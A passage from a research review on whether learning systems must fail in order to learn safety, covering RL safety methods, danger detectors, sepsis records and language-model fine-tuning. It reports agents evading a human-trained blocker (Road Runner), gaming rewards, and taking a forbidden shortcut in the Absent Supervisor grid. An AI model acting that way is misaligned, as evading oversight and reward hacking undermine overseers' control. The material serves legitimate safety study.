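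The oversight prevented catastrophes, but the agent still attempted them. The blocker depended on these attempts, because it learned from about 120 of them in Pong. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, it tried a forbidden move about once in 80 episodes.

Saunders and colleagues traced the agent's continued attempts at catastrophic actions to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned earlier as it trains on other things. The agent made even more attempts when they removed the randomness from its choices but let it keep learning, and none when they also turned off the learning. While it was learning, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 30%. A second agent, which they penalized heavily but stopped blocking after the first phase, kept causing catastrophes throughout training.

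The Pong agent periodically had to fail again to relearn what it had forgotten, whereas the agent on the cliff grid got past its falls. This need to relearn comes from one way of training neural networks, not from learning in general. An agent that kept practising on stored records of old failures might not need new ones.

Road Runner was harder. An agent in this game can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The blocker had presumably been trained on too few examples like this to recognise it.

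The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and trained the blocker again. The death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight, but that still meant one death in every 10,000 frames. Detection is harder when the agent being watched gains from getting past the detector.

Human time is the other limit. Saunders and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the seconds a person needs per observation by the number of observations per attempted catastrophe and by the number of attempts the blocker has to see. For Pong this gives

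0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it tried to enter only once in about 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples at that rate would take about 111 days. Oversight of this kind therefore takes the least time when the agent behaves badly early and often, and Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with agents that seek out catastrophes. They also chose only catastrophes that a person can avert at the last moment, which excludes cases like a car already sliding towards a wall, where the overseer would have had to act earlier.

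### Judging behaviour that has not happened

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan, Leike and colleagues, 2019) describes ReQueST, a method that doesn't require the agent to attempt anything dangerous in the world. A program first learns from recorded behaviour to predict what each action will do. It then makes up hypothetical sequences of behaviour and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It learns a reward from these labels, and the agent plans using that reward and the predictions.

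The program invents four kinds of run. Some have an uncertain predicted reward, and others are unlike anything the person has labelled. A third kind has a very low predicted reward, which gives the person unsafe behaviour to label. The fourth has a very high predicted reward and can expose reward hacking before the agent acts on it, because the person may see that the run is useless.

Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square with a goal near one corner and a trap near the opposite one. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained only on real runs learned nothing about the trap and failed 75% of the time.

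The researchers had arranged the square so that ordinary exploration would rarely find the trap, and they used a simulated person who always gave the right label. The program learned to predict results by behaving randomly, which could be dangerous in a real environment. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest reusing the same predictions for many tasks, so that any harm happens only once, or learning them from safe demonstrations.

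Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, replaced the simulated person and the random behaviour with real people. Their agent has a first-person view of a three-dimensional arena, where it has to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent eight hours each steering through the arena, after being told to explore it thoroughly but safely. Others spent ten hours in total judging imagined runs by drawing a curve that rose as the agent neared an apple and dropped as it neared the edge.

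An ordinary learner collected all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. ReQueST collected two apples on average, with 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events in training. The contractors caused all of those events by slipping off the edge while exploring. Rahtz and colleagues had not tried very hard to prevent this and thought that more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero.

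As a control, they also deleted every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole procedure, including new human judgements. The resulting agent was about as safe as before, so it had learned to avoid the edge without falling off it and without data from anyone who had. Its knowledge of harm still came from the contractors, who knew before the experiment that edges are dangerous.

In a second arena, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks, which it was supposed to leave alone. The ordinary learner pushed the blocks as far apart as possible, which kept its reward high until the episode ended, and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because its reward came from human judgements rather than the blocks. It still sometimes touched the blocks, especially in the smallest arenas.

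The method works only if people can recognise danger in an imagined run. Rahtz and colleagues think this is a reasonable assumption for present tasks, but expect that future systems may tamper in ways that people don't recognise.

### A teacher that steps in early

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction*, Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) gave a learning agent an automatic teacher with a few ready-made interventions. Each intervention moves the agent to a safe state whenever it enters a particular danger zone. The teacher chooses which intervention to use at each stage, much as parents teaching a child to cycle start with training wheels, then run alongside, and later rely on knee pads. The teacher doesn't have to know how to perform the task.

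In one version of Frozen Lake, the learner crosses slippery ice with many holes. Without a teacher, it failed thousands of times in training. A teacher that returned it to the start after every close call kept it from exploring enough to reach the goal. A teacher that moved it back a single step let it reach the goal, but the learner came to rely on a second chance that it would not have later. The best teacher began by moving the learner back a step, then switched to returning it to the start.

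The second task was to land a spacecraft on rugged ground without being able to sense its height above the surface. The interventions kept the craft inside a funnel above the landing pad, which was either narrow or wide. The averages over ten learners were:

| Teaching | Failures in training | Success afterwards | Failure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow funnel only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
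| Wide funnel only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

Switching from the narrow funnel to the wide one removed nearly all the training failures and produced a final policy about as good as one trained without a teacher. Learners that had only the narrow funnel failed most often once the teacher was gone, because they had seen too little of the space around the pad. Yet a comparison based only on training failures would have favored the narrow funnel. A safeguard can keep training failures low by limiting what the learner experiences, but the learner then makes its mistakes later.

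The figure of 1.6 also excludes the earlier learners used to tune the teacher. Turchetta and colleagues used 30 of them in Frozen Lake and scored each one by testing its final policy without protection, so some of those policies presumably failed. But one tuned teacher can serve many later learners. The teacher for the spacecraft worked about as well for learners with noisy sensors, which failed an average of 2.95 times in training, compared with 1,651.9 times without a teacher.

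The rescues may be hard to reproduce outside a simulator. In the landing task, the teacher moved the falling craft to a safe position and set its speed to zero. Turchetta and colleagues cite systems that prevent aircraft from stalling as nearly perfect real-world safeguards, but somebody has to build such a system before the learner can start.

### Learning safety before the task

An agent can also learn to avoid failure before it learns anything else. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, compare this to hikers, who can explore unfamiliar terrain because they already know how not to fall. They first trained a safety policy in simulation for at least two million steps. Then they stopped updating it and trained a second policy to reach various positions. The safety policy takes over when it estimates that returning to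 a stable state would take too long or that the agent is too close to a limit.

They tried this with a cart that balances a pole and with a simulated drone. In both tasks, an agent that does nothing soon fails, and it cannot recover from some states. Some runs had no mistakes, while the worst had 27 in 500,000 steps with the cart and 7 in a million with the drone.

The difference came mainly from the first phase. Three separate runs with the best of four safety policies for the cart had no mistakes, while one run with the worst had more than 25. In every failure with the cart, the safety policy was already in control, so the switch had come too late. In a typical case, the networks' estimates of the danger differed widely just beforehand. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues conclude that the safety policy had too little training in those states. They suggest treating such differences as a warning,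 or letting the safety policy continue learning.

With the safety policy, the cart also reached fewer positions, about 70% compared with 98% for an ordinary learner, partly because some positions were close to the limits. When the researchers made the safety policy take over earlier, the mistakes disappeared, but the cart reached far fewer positions.

The method moves most of the failures to an earlier phase. The safety policy began with 5,000 random moves in environments where random moves lead to mistakes, so it must have failed many times before the count began. Those failures were harmless because they happened in a simulator. But the second phase was also simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether a safety policy trained in a simulator would still be safe on a real drone in the wind.

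*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports zero failures during training for a simulated car in a successor to Safety Gym. A filter checks each action the learner proposes by simulating it, followed by a cautious fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car could still come to a safe stop. In five runs on each of two tasks, the car never hit an obstacle or crossed a wall while learning. By the end of training, it performed as well as or better than learners without a filter, and on one task it learned considerably faster, probably because it spent no time on crashes.

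A simpler filter used only a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. It allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred with CPO or with a learner whose episodes simply ended at each violation. Checking whether the car can stop seems to explain the difference.

Oh and colleagues also proved that if a filter blocks every action that could lead to failure and no others, a learner that would ordinarily converge on the best policy will converge on the best safe one. Their experiment used an approximate filter, whose fallback policy had learned by trial and error in a simulator, so the count of zero failures covers only the later training. The filter also consulted a simulator of the car's environment at every step, whereas a real car would have to rely on predictions that might be wrong.

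### Physical robots

A robot that learns outside a simulator needs somebody to pick it up when it falls. The drone that Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned with SafeOpt was an exception. Ha and colleagues found that people had to reset the Minitaur, a small walking robot, less often as its policy improved. However, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues note that Ha and colleagues' method did not enforce the safety limits during exploration.

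Self-driving cars rely on people more directly. A human driver takes control when they expect the system to do badly, which Saunders and colleagues say happens often early in development. Because these interventions may prevent accidents, the number of interventions is a better guide to how the system behaves than the number of accidents. A driver who intervenes too late can also be hurt, whereas the overseers in the Atari experiment gave their time but faced no physical danger.

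Some tasks leave no time to intervene. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup is safe until the robot opens its grip, and then it is too late to save it. They suggest the robot could practise with plastic cups, in the hope that what it learns about dropping them carries over to porcelain.

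## Tests of detectors that warn before harm

A warning about the porcelain cup has to come before the robot opens its grip. To learn the warning signs, a detector needs examples of states that came before harm. Researchers have taken these examples from the learner's own failures, other learners' failures and the records of hospital patients who died. One group, however, trained a detector without marking anything as harm.

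### Learning from the last steps before a failure

The most direct way to get examples is to let the agent fail and mark the steps that led there. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, did this with a second neural network, which they call a fear model. Whenever an episode ends in catastrophe, the program stores the last k states as dangerous and the earlier ones as safe. The fear model learns to tell the two groups apart. Its output F, between 0 and 1, then lowers the value that the agent learns to expect from a move:

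value = reward + best expected future reward − λ × F(next state)

The designer chooses λ, which sets the size of the penalty. The method requires somebody to recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but does not require knowing beforehand what leads to one.

The fear model addresses a problem that Lipton and colleagues demonstrate with a toy game, Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill can step left or right, earns more the higher it stands, and dies if it steps off either end. To play well, it only has to move right when below a certain height and left when above it. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, soon finds a good policy and stops dying. But as training continues, it drifts into always moving right and dies again.

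This happens because a DQN typically trains on a store of recent experience. Once the agent avoids the edge, newer, uneventful steps push the old deaths out of the store, and nothing in the remaining data discourages it from going back. Keeping every step doesn't help much, because the deaths become a tiny share of the data. Twenty deaths are 0.2% of 10,000 stored steps but only 0.002% of a million. The Pong agent that kept trying forbidden moves had the same problem. Lipton and colleagues compare it to a self-driving car that must run over a few pedestrians every so often to remember that this is bad.

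The fear model draws half of its training examples from its own permanent store of dangerous states. With this addition, every agent in Adventure Seeker still had to fail at first but stopped dying within 14 runs. Lipton and colleagues also tried showing a DQN its old catastrophes more often, without a fear model, and it did no better than an ordinary DQN. A store of old failures may therefore not be enough by itself, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent also needs to learn about the zone around a catastrophe.

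The zone has to be wide enough to give the agent time to avoid danger. In Adventure Seeker the player can turn back with only a few steps' notice, so Lipton and colleagues set the zone to 5 steps. They first used a short zone in Cart-Pole as well, where the agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. Some agents then survived for millions of steps, while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model had learned to recognise danger only in the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole. When they widened the zone to 20 steps, agents with the fear model far outperformed those without it. In the more successful runs, the model often gave outputs between 0.1 and 0.5, which probably helped the agent to steer away gradually. However, a wider zone also labels as dangerous some states from which the agent could easily have recovered.

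Lipton and colleagues don't report how often the fear model missed danger or raised false alarms. Its output also isn't a true probability, because half of its training examples are dangerous however rare danger is. If 1% of the states an agent visits are dangerous, an output of 0.9 means the actual chance of danger is only about 8%. This doesn't matter much when the output is used as a penalty, because the designer can adjust the penalty's size, but it would badly mislead an operator who took the output as the probability of danger.

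They prove that if the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in the danger zone, the penalty lowers the average reward by at most λε. With λ = 40, as in Adventure Seeker, and ε = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04 points per step. The condition is hardest to meet when the reward keeps rising right up to the point of harm, as for a robot barber that gets more reward for a closer shave.

The agent can also accept the penalty if the reward is high enough. In three Atari games, Lipton and colleagues counted every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids the fear model led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In Seaquest it led to higher scores but about as many deaths as before, perhaps because the agent found a way to trade lives for points.

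### Overestimating danger on purpose

A detector can instead block any action whose estimated risk is above a limit. Underestimating risk is then the dangerous error. If an action has a 5% chance of causing failure but the detector estimates 2%, an agent with a 3% limit will take it. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a detector, called a safety critic, to overestimate risk (*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, 2020).

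The critic learns only from a signal that a failure has occurred. Its training rule raises the estimated risk of actions the current policy would choose and lowers that of actions already in the data, so untried actions tend to look more dangerous. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and takes it if its estimated risk is below a threshold. Otherwise it draws again, up to 100 times. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

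If the estimate is never below the true risk, a policy that keeps the estimate within a limit also keeps the true risk within it. The actual proof has to allow for two sources of error. With high probability, a new policy's chance of failing in an episode is at most

limit + sampling error + allowance for the policy change − overestimate

The sampling error arises because the agent estimates its failure rate from a finite number of episodes. The allowance is needed because the critic learned from the old policy's experience, and the new policy may visit different states. The algorithm keeps the allowance small by changing the policy only a little at a time. If the limit is 3%, the sampling error is 1 percentage point and the allowance is 2 points, the overestimate must amount to at least 3 points to keep the true failure rate within the limit.

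Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to avoid traps, push a block without toplling it, or walk on four legs without falling. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, and the robots performed their tasks about as well or better. A stricter limit led to fewer failures but slower learning, as the proof predicts. Learning slows partly because a critic that overestimates risk also blocks harmless actions, so the agent never finds out that they are safe.

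Even with the limit set to zero, the robots failed quite a few times early in training, when the critic's estimates were still poor. The failure rate usually fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues say that an agent that learns about danger only from a failure signal must fail a few times. They also prove that if the designer tightens the limit at the right pace, total failures grow at most in proportion to the square root of the length of training, so training four times as long only doubles the bound.

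### Recovery policies trained on recorded failures

A new learner can avoid many of these early failures if its detector has already learned from other agents' failures. Zhang and colleagues trained their detector, and the recovery policy that takes over from the learner, on two million recorded steps. Half came from training an ordinary learner with no safety limit. Its failures were too similar, so the researchers took the other half from random actions. To focus on danger, they kept only the last 100 steps before each violation.

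They then froze both parts and trained new learners on Safety Gym tasks, ending the episode at every violation. On the three harder tasks, the number of violations during training was:

| Robot | No safety method | Learns limits during training | Older recovery method | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 12,375 | 5,739 | 408 | 236 |
| Car | 14,850 | 6,199 | 1,006 | 786 |
| Doggo | 31,450 | 10,825 | 546 | 706 |

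Both recovery methods learned from recorded failures beforehand and had far fewer violations than the other learners. The older method bases its estimate of danger on the learner's current policy, while the newer one, by Zhang and colleagues, uses the recovery policy. The newer method had somewhat more violations with Doggo, but it let the learner explore much more. The point robot earned 14.1 points with the newer method and 1.2 with the older one.

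The newer detector also seems to have raised fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues attached each method to a policy already trained without any safety limit. With the point robot, the older method took over on 55% of steps and still allowed violations in 11.6% of test episodes. The newer one took over on 28% of steps and allowed no violations in 500 episodes. Doggo was harder to protect, and the newer method took over on 78% of its steps.

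The detector needed the failures in the recorded data, but the table does not count them. Training on recorded data alone did not produce a safe policy. Zhang and colleagues trained one policy this way, and it committed no violations during training because it never acted. In tests with the point robot, it committed a violation in 76% of episodes. Adding the recovery policy reduced this to 4%.

### Learning what cannot be undone

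Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, trained a detector without labels for harm. It receives two observations from the same run, in random order, and predicts which came first. In recordings of a kitchen, a door goes from closed to open about as often as from open to closed, but a plate is always whole before it is broken. If the detector can confidently order two states, the change from one to the other is probably hard to undo.

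Suppose an action takes the agent from state A to state B. Let p be the probability that A comes after B when both appear in a run. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of returning to A under its current policy is at most 2p. If p is 0.01, the chance is at most 2%.

However, the detector can misclassify habitual moves as irreversible. If a robot always visits the kitchen before the bedroom, the detector may treat the move as one-way, even though the robot could walk back. The method therefore works best with agents whose policies keep changing and include some randomness.

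Grinsztajn and colleagues tested the detector on a grid called Turf, where an agent can reach its goal along a stone path or across grass, but stepping on the grass spoils it. The reward doesn't depend on the grass. They trained the detector on an agent that moved at random, then used it to block any action whose estimated reversibility was below 0.2. Over ten runs, new learners reached the goal without spoiling any grass during training, though they learned more slowly. The random agent had presumably trampled a lot of grass, but nobody had to label this as damage.

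In a version of Cart-Pole that lasts up to 50,000 steps, the detector learned from random runs that averaged only 20 steps. With a suitable threshold, an agent that moved at random except when the detector blocked it could keep the pole up seemingly forever. Two standard learners kept it up for at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The result is impressive, but the task suits the method unusually well, because a tilt that is hard to reverse is almost the same as a coming failure.

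The threshold has to fit the task. If it is too low, the detector misses irreversible actions, and if it is too high, the agent may be unable to learn. Some actions can be undone only by a long route. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, Grinsztajn and colleagues show a push against a wall that takes at least 17 moves to undo. A penalty based on their detector still helped an agent solve a set of 1,000 levels, and the detector's estimates were mostly accurate.

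*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for comparing only states within a fixed window of time, which hides longer routes back to an earlier state, and for applying one threshold everywhere. It proposes a running estimate of reversibility over a chosen number of steps and a way to roll the agent back after a bad move. Rolling back is easy only in a simulator. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) pairs a detector of irreversible states with requests for outside help.

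Some irreversible moves in Sokoban are necessary, like the tailoring robot's cut, because a box may belong where the player can't move it again. A penalty still allows such a move if the reward is large enough, but a strict block might make the level impossible to finish.

### Patients who had already died

Doctors can't let a program learn which treatments kill by trying them on patients, but hospital records already contain many deaths. Fatemi and colleagues applied their method for finding dead ends to the records of 19,611 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Of these patients, 1,881 had died.

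For each four-hour period, the records listed 44 measurements and one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network learned to estimate the lowest achievable risk of death after each treatment, and another the highest achievable chance of recovery. Fatemi and colleagues trained both networks on three quarters of the patients, including 1,509 who died, and tested them on 2,660 patients who survived and 282 who died.

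Fatemi and colleagues gave a patient's state a red flag if the median treatment had an estimated risk of death of at least 25% and an estimated chance of recovery of at most 75%. For a yellow flag, the thresholds were 15% and 85%. These thresholds are much looser than the definition of a dead end, so a red flag is closer to a warning of high risk. They caution that doctors should not take a red flag as proof that a patient cannot be saved.

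The earliest warnings were rare. Up to 48 hours before death, the method flagged 2.7% of non-survivors as having entered a dead end, and wrongly flagged 0.2% of survivors. If those shares apply to the whole test group, the method flagged about eight patients who died and five who lived.

Flags that persisted were more reliable. A red flag lasted more than eight hours for 32.6% of non-survivors but only 0.5% of survivors. In the test group, that is about 92 patients who died and 13 who lived, so roughly 87% of patients with a lasting red flag died. But about two thirds of the non-survivors never had a red flag that lasted that long. Only 13.9% of non-survivors had a red flag throughout their final eight hours, and 5% throughout their final 24.

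The networks also rated individual treatments, and at 24 hours before death they classified more than 12% of those given to non-survivors as harmful, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. It is much harder to establish whether those treatments did harm.

Fatemi and colleagues compared 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around the time of their first red or yellow flag. Before the flag, the two groups had similar estimated risks and similar scores on a standard measure of organ failure. Their condition changed sharply four to eight hours before the flag, just as doctors greatly increased the doses of fluid and vasopressors. Afterwards the survivors improved and the others declined. The networks' estimates indicated that better treatments had been available to both groups. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that the patients were not inherently different and that treatment choices may have contributed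 to some of the deaths.

The evidence for this conclusion is fairly weak. Two patients may have similar measurements but differ in ways the records don't include. Doctors tend to give stronger treatment to patients who seem to be getting worse, so the decline may have caused the treatment. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving similar patients different treatments, but records can't show what would have happened to the same patient under a different treatment. Fatemi and colleagues also hadn't tested the method at another hospital or asked doctors to review the treatments it advised against.

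In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi tried to warn earlier by looking at the worst outcomes rather than the average. Suppose 4 out of 100 equally likely futures end in death. The average risk is 4%, well below a 25% threshold. Among the worst ten, the risk is 40%, so a detector that looks only at those would raise a flag.

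They compared the two approaches on the records of 6,188 sepsis patients, 836 of whom had died. The new detector raised its flags about ten hours earlier on average. It also better distinguished patients who died from survivors, scoring 0.79 against 0.66 for the older method. This score is the chance that a detector rates a random patient who died as higher risk than a random survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

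Killian and colleagues also got this improvement without looking at the worst outcomes, by adding a training penalty that made the older method more pessimistic and raised its score to 0.77. The new detector flagged survivors earlier by about as much as it did non-survivors, so some of its false alarms also came earlier. A hospital would have to decide whether ten more hours to treat patients in real danger justify these extra hours of false alarm. Killian and colleagues do not claim that any treatment caused the outcome that followed.

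### Language models with one bit of warning

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (April 2026), Víctor Gallego studied how much a language model could learn from a perfect danger detector. After each action, the agent receives one bit indicating only whether that action was dangerous, so it has to work out for itself what to avoid next time.

Gallego used five of the 2017 gridworlds and two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The model plans all its moves for an episode at once. After three episodes, it reviews its plans, rewards and warnings and writes a short list of rules, which it receives as instructions in the next round. The model's weights never change, so everything it has learned is in those rules, which a person can read and correct. In a grid where the agent can push a box irreversibly into a corner, Claude learned that it was dangerous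 to enter the box's cell from the north but safe from the west.

Gallego reports that the models found safe behaviour within 5 to 15 episodes. In the one Claude run that he breaks down by round, on four of the grids the agent triggered two or three warnings in the first three episodes and none afterwards, and on the fifth it was safe from the start. The results for Absent Supervisor are less clear, because the text gives a safe hidden score of 41 for both models, but the main table gives Claude a median of 25, with a range from 17 to 41.

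The models needed very few failures partly because they already knew a lot about grids, obstacles and danger from their training on human text. They also needed to understand how the task worked. When given only a minimal description of the grid, they couldn't think of another route, and the warnings were useless. The method also worked in five text scenarios based on the grids, such as migrating a database without irreversibly overwriting data. By the last round, neither model triggered any warnings in these scenarios.

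Gallego repeated the experiment without the warnings, so the agent had only its reward to reflect on. On Boat Race, where the agent should go clockwise around a track, Claude's hidden score fell from 20 to −10 in two rounds. In the task with the box, Claude kept choosing the shorter, unsafe route. Gallego concludes that an agent reflecting on reward alone uses that reflection to justify and speed up reward hacking.

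This conclusion seems too strong. On Boat Race, the visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so the agent was not gaining reward at the expense of safety. The agent received the message "No safety warnings" after every episode, even when it had done something dangerous, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of reflecting on reward from the effect of being told that everything was fine. Reflection on reward alone led to safe behaviour in some cases, such as the whisky grid, where drinking the whisky also lowers the visible reward.

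In another test, Gallego added false warnings to as many as 50% of the safe steps and told Claude that some warnings might be wrong. At the highest rate, the average hidden score on the five grids was 15% lower than with perfect warnings. The average hides large differences:

| Grid | Loss at 50% false warnings |
|---|---|
| Off Switch | 0% |
| Whisky and Gold | 0% |
| Boat Race | 0% |
| Side Effects (the box) | 19% |
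| Absent Supervisor | 59% |

These percentages understate the problem. In Absent Supervisor, the hidden score fell from 41 to 17, which is what an agent gets for taking the forbidden shortcut. In Side Effects, it fell from 43 to 35, the score for pushing the box into the corner. On both grids, the agent did no better than if it had learned nothing from the warnings. Of the other three, Boat Race was safe from the start and the whisky grid could be learned from reward alone. Only in Off Switch did the agent need the warnings and still manage to use them when half of its safe steps triggered false ones.

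More false warnings didn't always lead to worse results. Claude's hidden score on Boat Race dropped to −10 when only 5% of safe steps triggered false warnings, but it recovered at higher rates. Gallego suggests that a few false warnings misled the agent, while a larger number led it to treat warnings as unreliable and look for patterns across episodes. For example, at higher rates it wrote a rule to treat an action as dangerous only if that action had triggered a warning at the same place in at least two episodes.

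He didn't test missed warnings but expects them to do more damage than false ones. An agent can discover that a warning was false by comparing several episodes, but it has nothing to compare if the detector never reacts to a danger.

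## Experiments on language models with bad examples and bad outputs

The models that learned from one-bit danger warnings needed few failures partly because they had already picked up a lot about danger from text. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on chosen examples or with rewards. The question of whether such a model must behave badly to learn to behave well is therefore three questions: whether it has to read about bad behaviour, produce it, or be rewarded for it.

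### What on-policy learning can punish

Fine-tuning with rewards is usually on-policy learning. In a common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

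Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt with probability 0.001. The chance that a group of eight samples contains at least one is

1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.8%

Training can punish a harmful answer only after the model writes one. This takes 1,000 answers on average, so more than 99% of groups of eight contain no harmful answer. When one does appear, it has a large effect. If it scores 0 and the other seven score 1, its advantage is about −2.6, while each of the others gets about +0.4.

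Training can also make a harmful answer less likely without ever sampling it. Probabilities add up to 1, so making good answers more likely leaves less probability for the rest. A model that learns to refuse one dangerous request also tends to refuse similar ones. But neither effect guarantees that a particular harmful answer becomes less likely, and what a model learns in one context can also make it behave worse in others.

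### Bad examples from outside

A developer who doesn't want to wait for a rare failure can supply one. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), each training example has a prompt, a good answer g and a bad answer b. Training raises

log [π(g) / π₀(g)] − log [π(b) / π₀(b)]

where π(g) is the probability that the model now gives answer g, and π₀(g) is the probability before training. The model can raise this quantity by making g more likely or b less likely. The bad answer can come from a person or another model, so training can push against an answer that the model itself would give once in a million tries. As with recorded crashes, somebody or something still had to produce the bad example.

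Demonstrations of refusal contain no harmful answers. The training text pairs a dangerous request with a polite refusal. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds such refusals to pretraining, along with harmful material rewritten in a safe context and tags that mark unsafe text. Timing seems to matter too. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) reports benefits from adding safety data at the start of pretraining or a fifth of the way through.

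### Reading toxic text

Developers commonly filter toxic text out of pretraining data. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering makes a model harder to correct later. They trained small language models, with about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25%, and they trained two models for each share.

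They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including DPO and steering. Steering finds a direction in a model's internal activity that separates toxic from harmless text, and shifts the activity away from the toxic side as the model writes. The scores below measure the toxicity of the models' output on one test, from 0 to 100.

| Pretraining text | No correction | DPO | Weak steering | Strong steering |
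|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.4 | 38.9 | 36.3 | 19.8 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.5 | 27.5 | 16.3 | 2.6 |

Before correction, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the one trained without it, but it was less toxic after every correction in the table, often by a wide margin. Li and colleagues attribute this to a network having more concepts than internal dimensions, which makes the concepts' directions overlap. A concept that is rare in the training text tends to overlap more with others, so steering away from it disturbs unrelated things. In a toy network, the overlap shrank as they added more data about the rare concept.

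Strong steering made both models worse at predicting ordinary text, which the toxicity scores don't measure. The 4chan model's error rose from 2.62 to 3.23, a bigger rise than the clean model's. The fairer comparison is between the 4chan model with weak steering and the clean model with strong steering. The 4chan model was still less toxic, at 16.3 against 19.8, and predicted ordinary text better, with an error of 2.65 against 2.88.

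The benefit was small after fine-tuning on good demonstrations, with toxicity at 39.3 for the clean model and 37.6 for the one trained with 4chan text. With steering, the benefit peaked at 10% 4chan text and then shrank. The models were also very small, so the best share for a large model could be quite different.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found strong benefits from filtering a different kind of text. The researchers wanted to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of models that anyone can download and modify. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and their stronger filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing biology for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words).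 Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner.

The two results don't conflict, because Li and colleagues measured how a model behaves after its developer has corrected it, while O'Brien and colleagues measured what an attacker can get out of it. The kinds of harm also differ. A model can assemble an insult from ordinary words, and the model trained only on clean text was still fairly toxic. But a model can't easily work out a laboratory technique that was missing from its training data. O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering has a limit even for knowledge, since their models could use the dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt.

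Bad data can still do harm, despite the 4chan result. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports that adding a small proportion of unsafe examples to training made three models less safe. On one test, an 8-billion-parameter model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 62% to 86%. This matches the "no correction" column above, where the 4chan model did worse.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) distinguishes filtering out dangerous knowledge from filtering out text that might make a model inclined to misbehave, such as stories about AI systems that turn against people. Some developers combine filtering with later correction. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the Beam model's developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of its pretraining text, later trained a separate model on safety principles, and merged that model's behaviour into the final one.

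So training on some text about bad behaviour can make a model easier to correct, at least for toxicity. None of these experiments shows that such training is necessary, since even the clean model became much less toxic under strong steering.

### Learning from bad outputs alone

A model can in principle learn a right answer from punishment alone. Suppose it answers a question with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B is right. If training removes A and the other probabilities grow in proportion, B rises to 60% and C to 40%. If training then removes C, only B is left, even though the model was never rewarded for it.

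This works because there were only two wrong answers and B was already fairly likely. If the model starts with a million equally likely wrong answers and one right one, ruling out a thousand of them makes the right one only about 0.1% more likely. A model learning from failures alone may therefore need to rule out only a few mistakes if it has good prior knowledge, but without it the model could fail for a very long time.

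Methods that compare answers within a group, such as GRPO, have a second difficulty. If every attempt fails, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage, and training makes it more likely. The 2017 gridworlds are an example.

### Prior knowledge as a help and an obstacle

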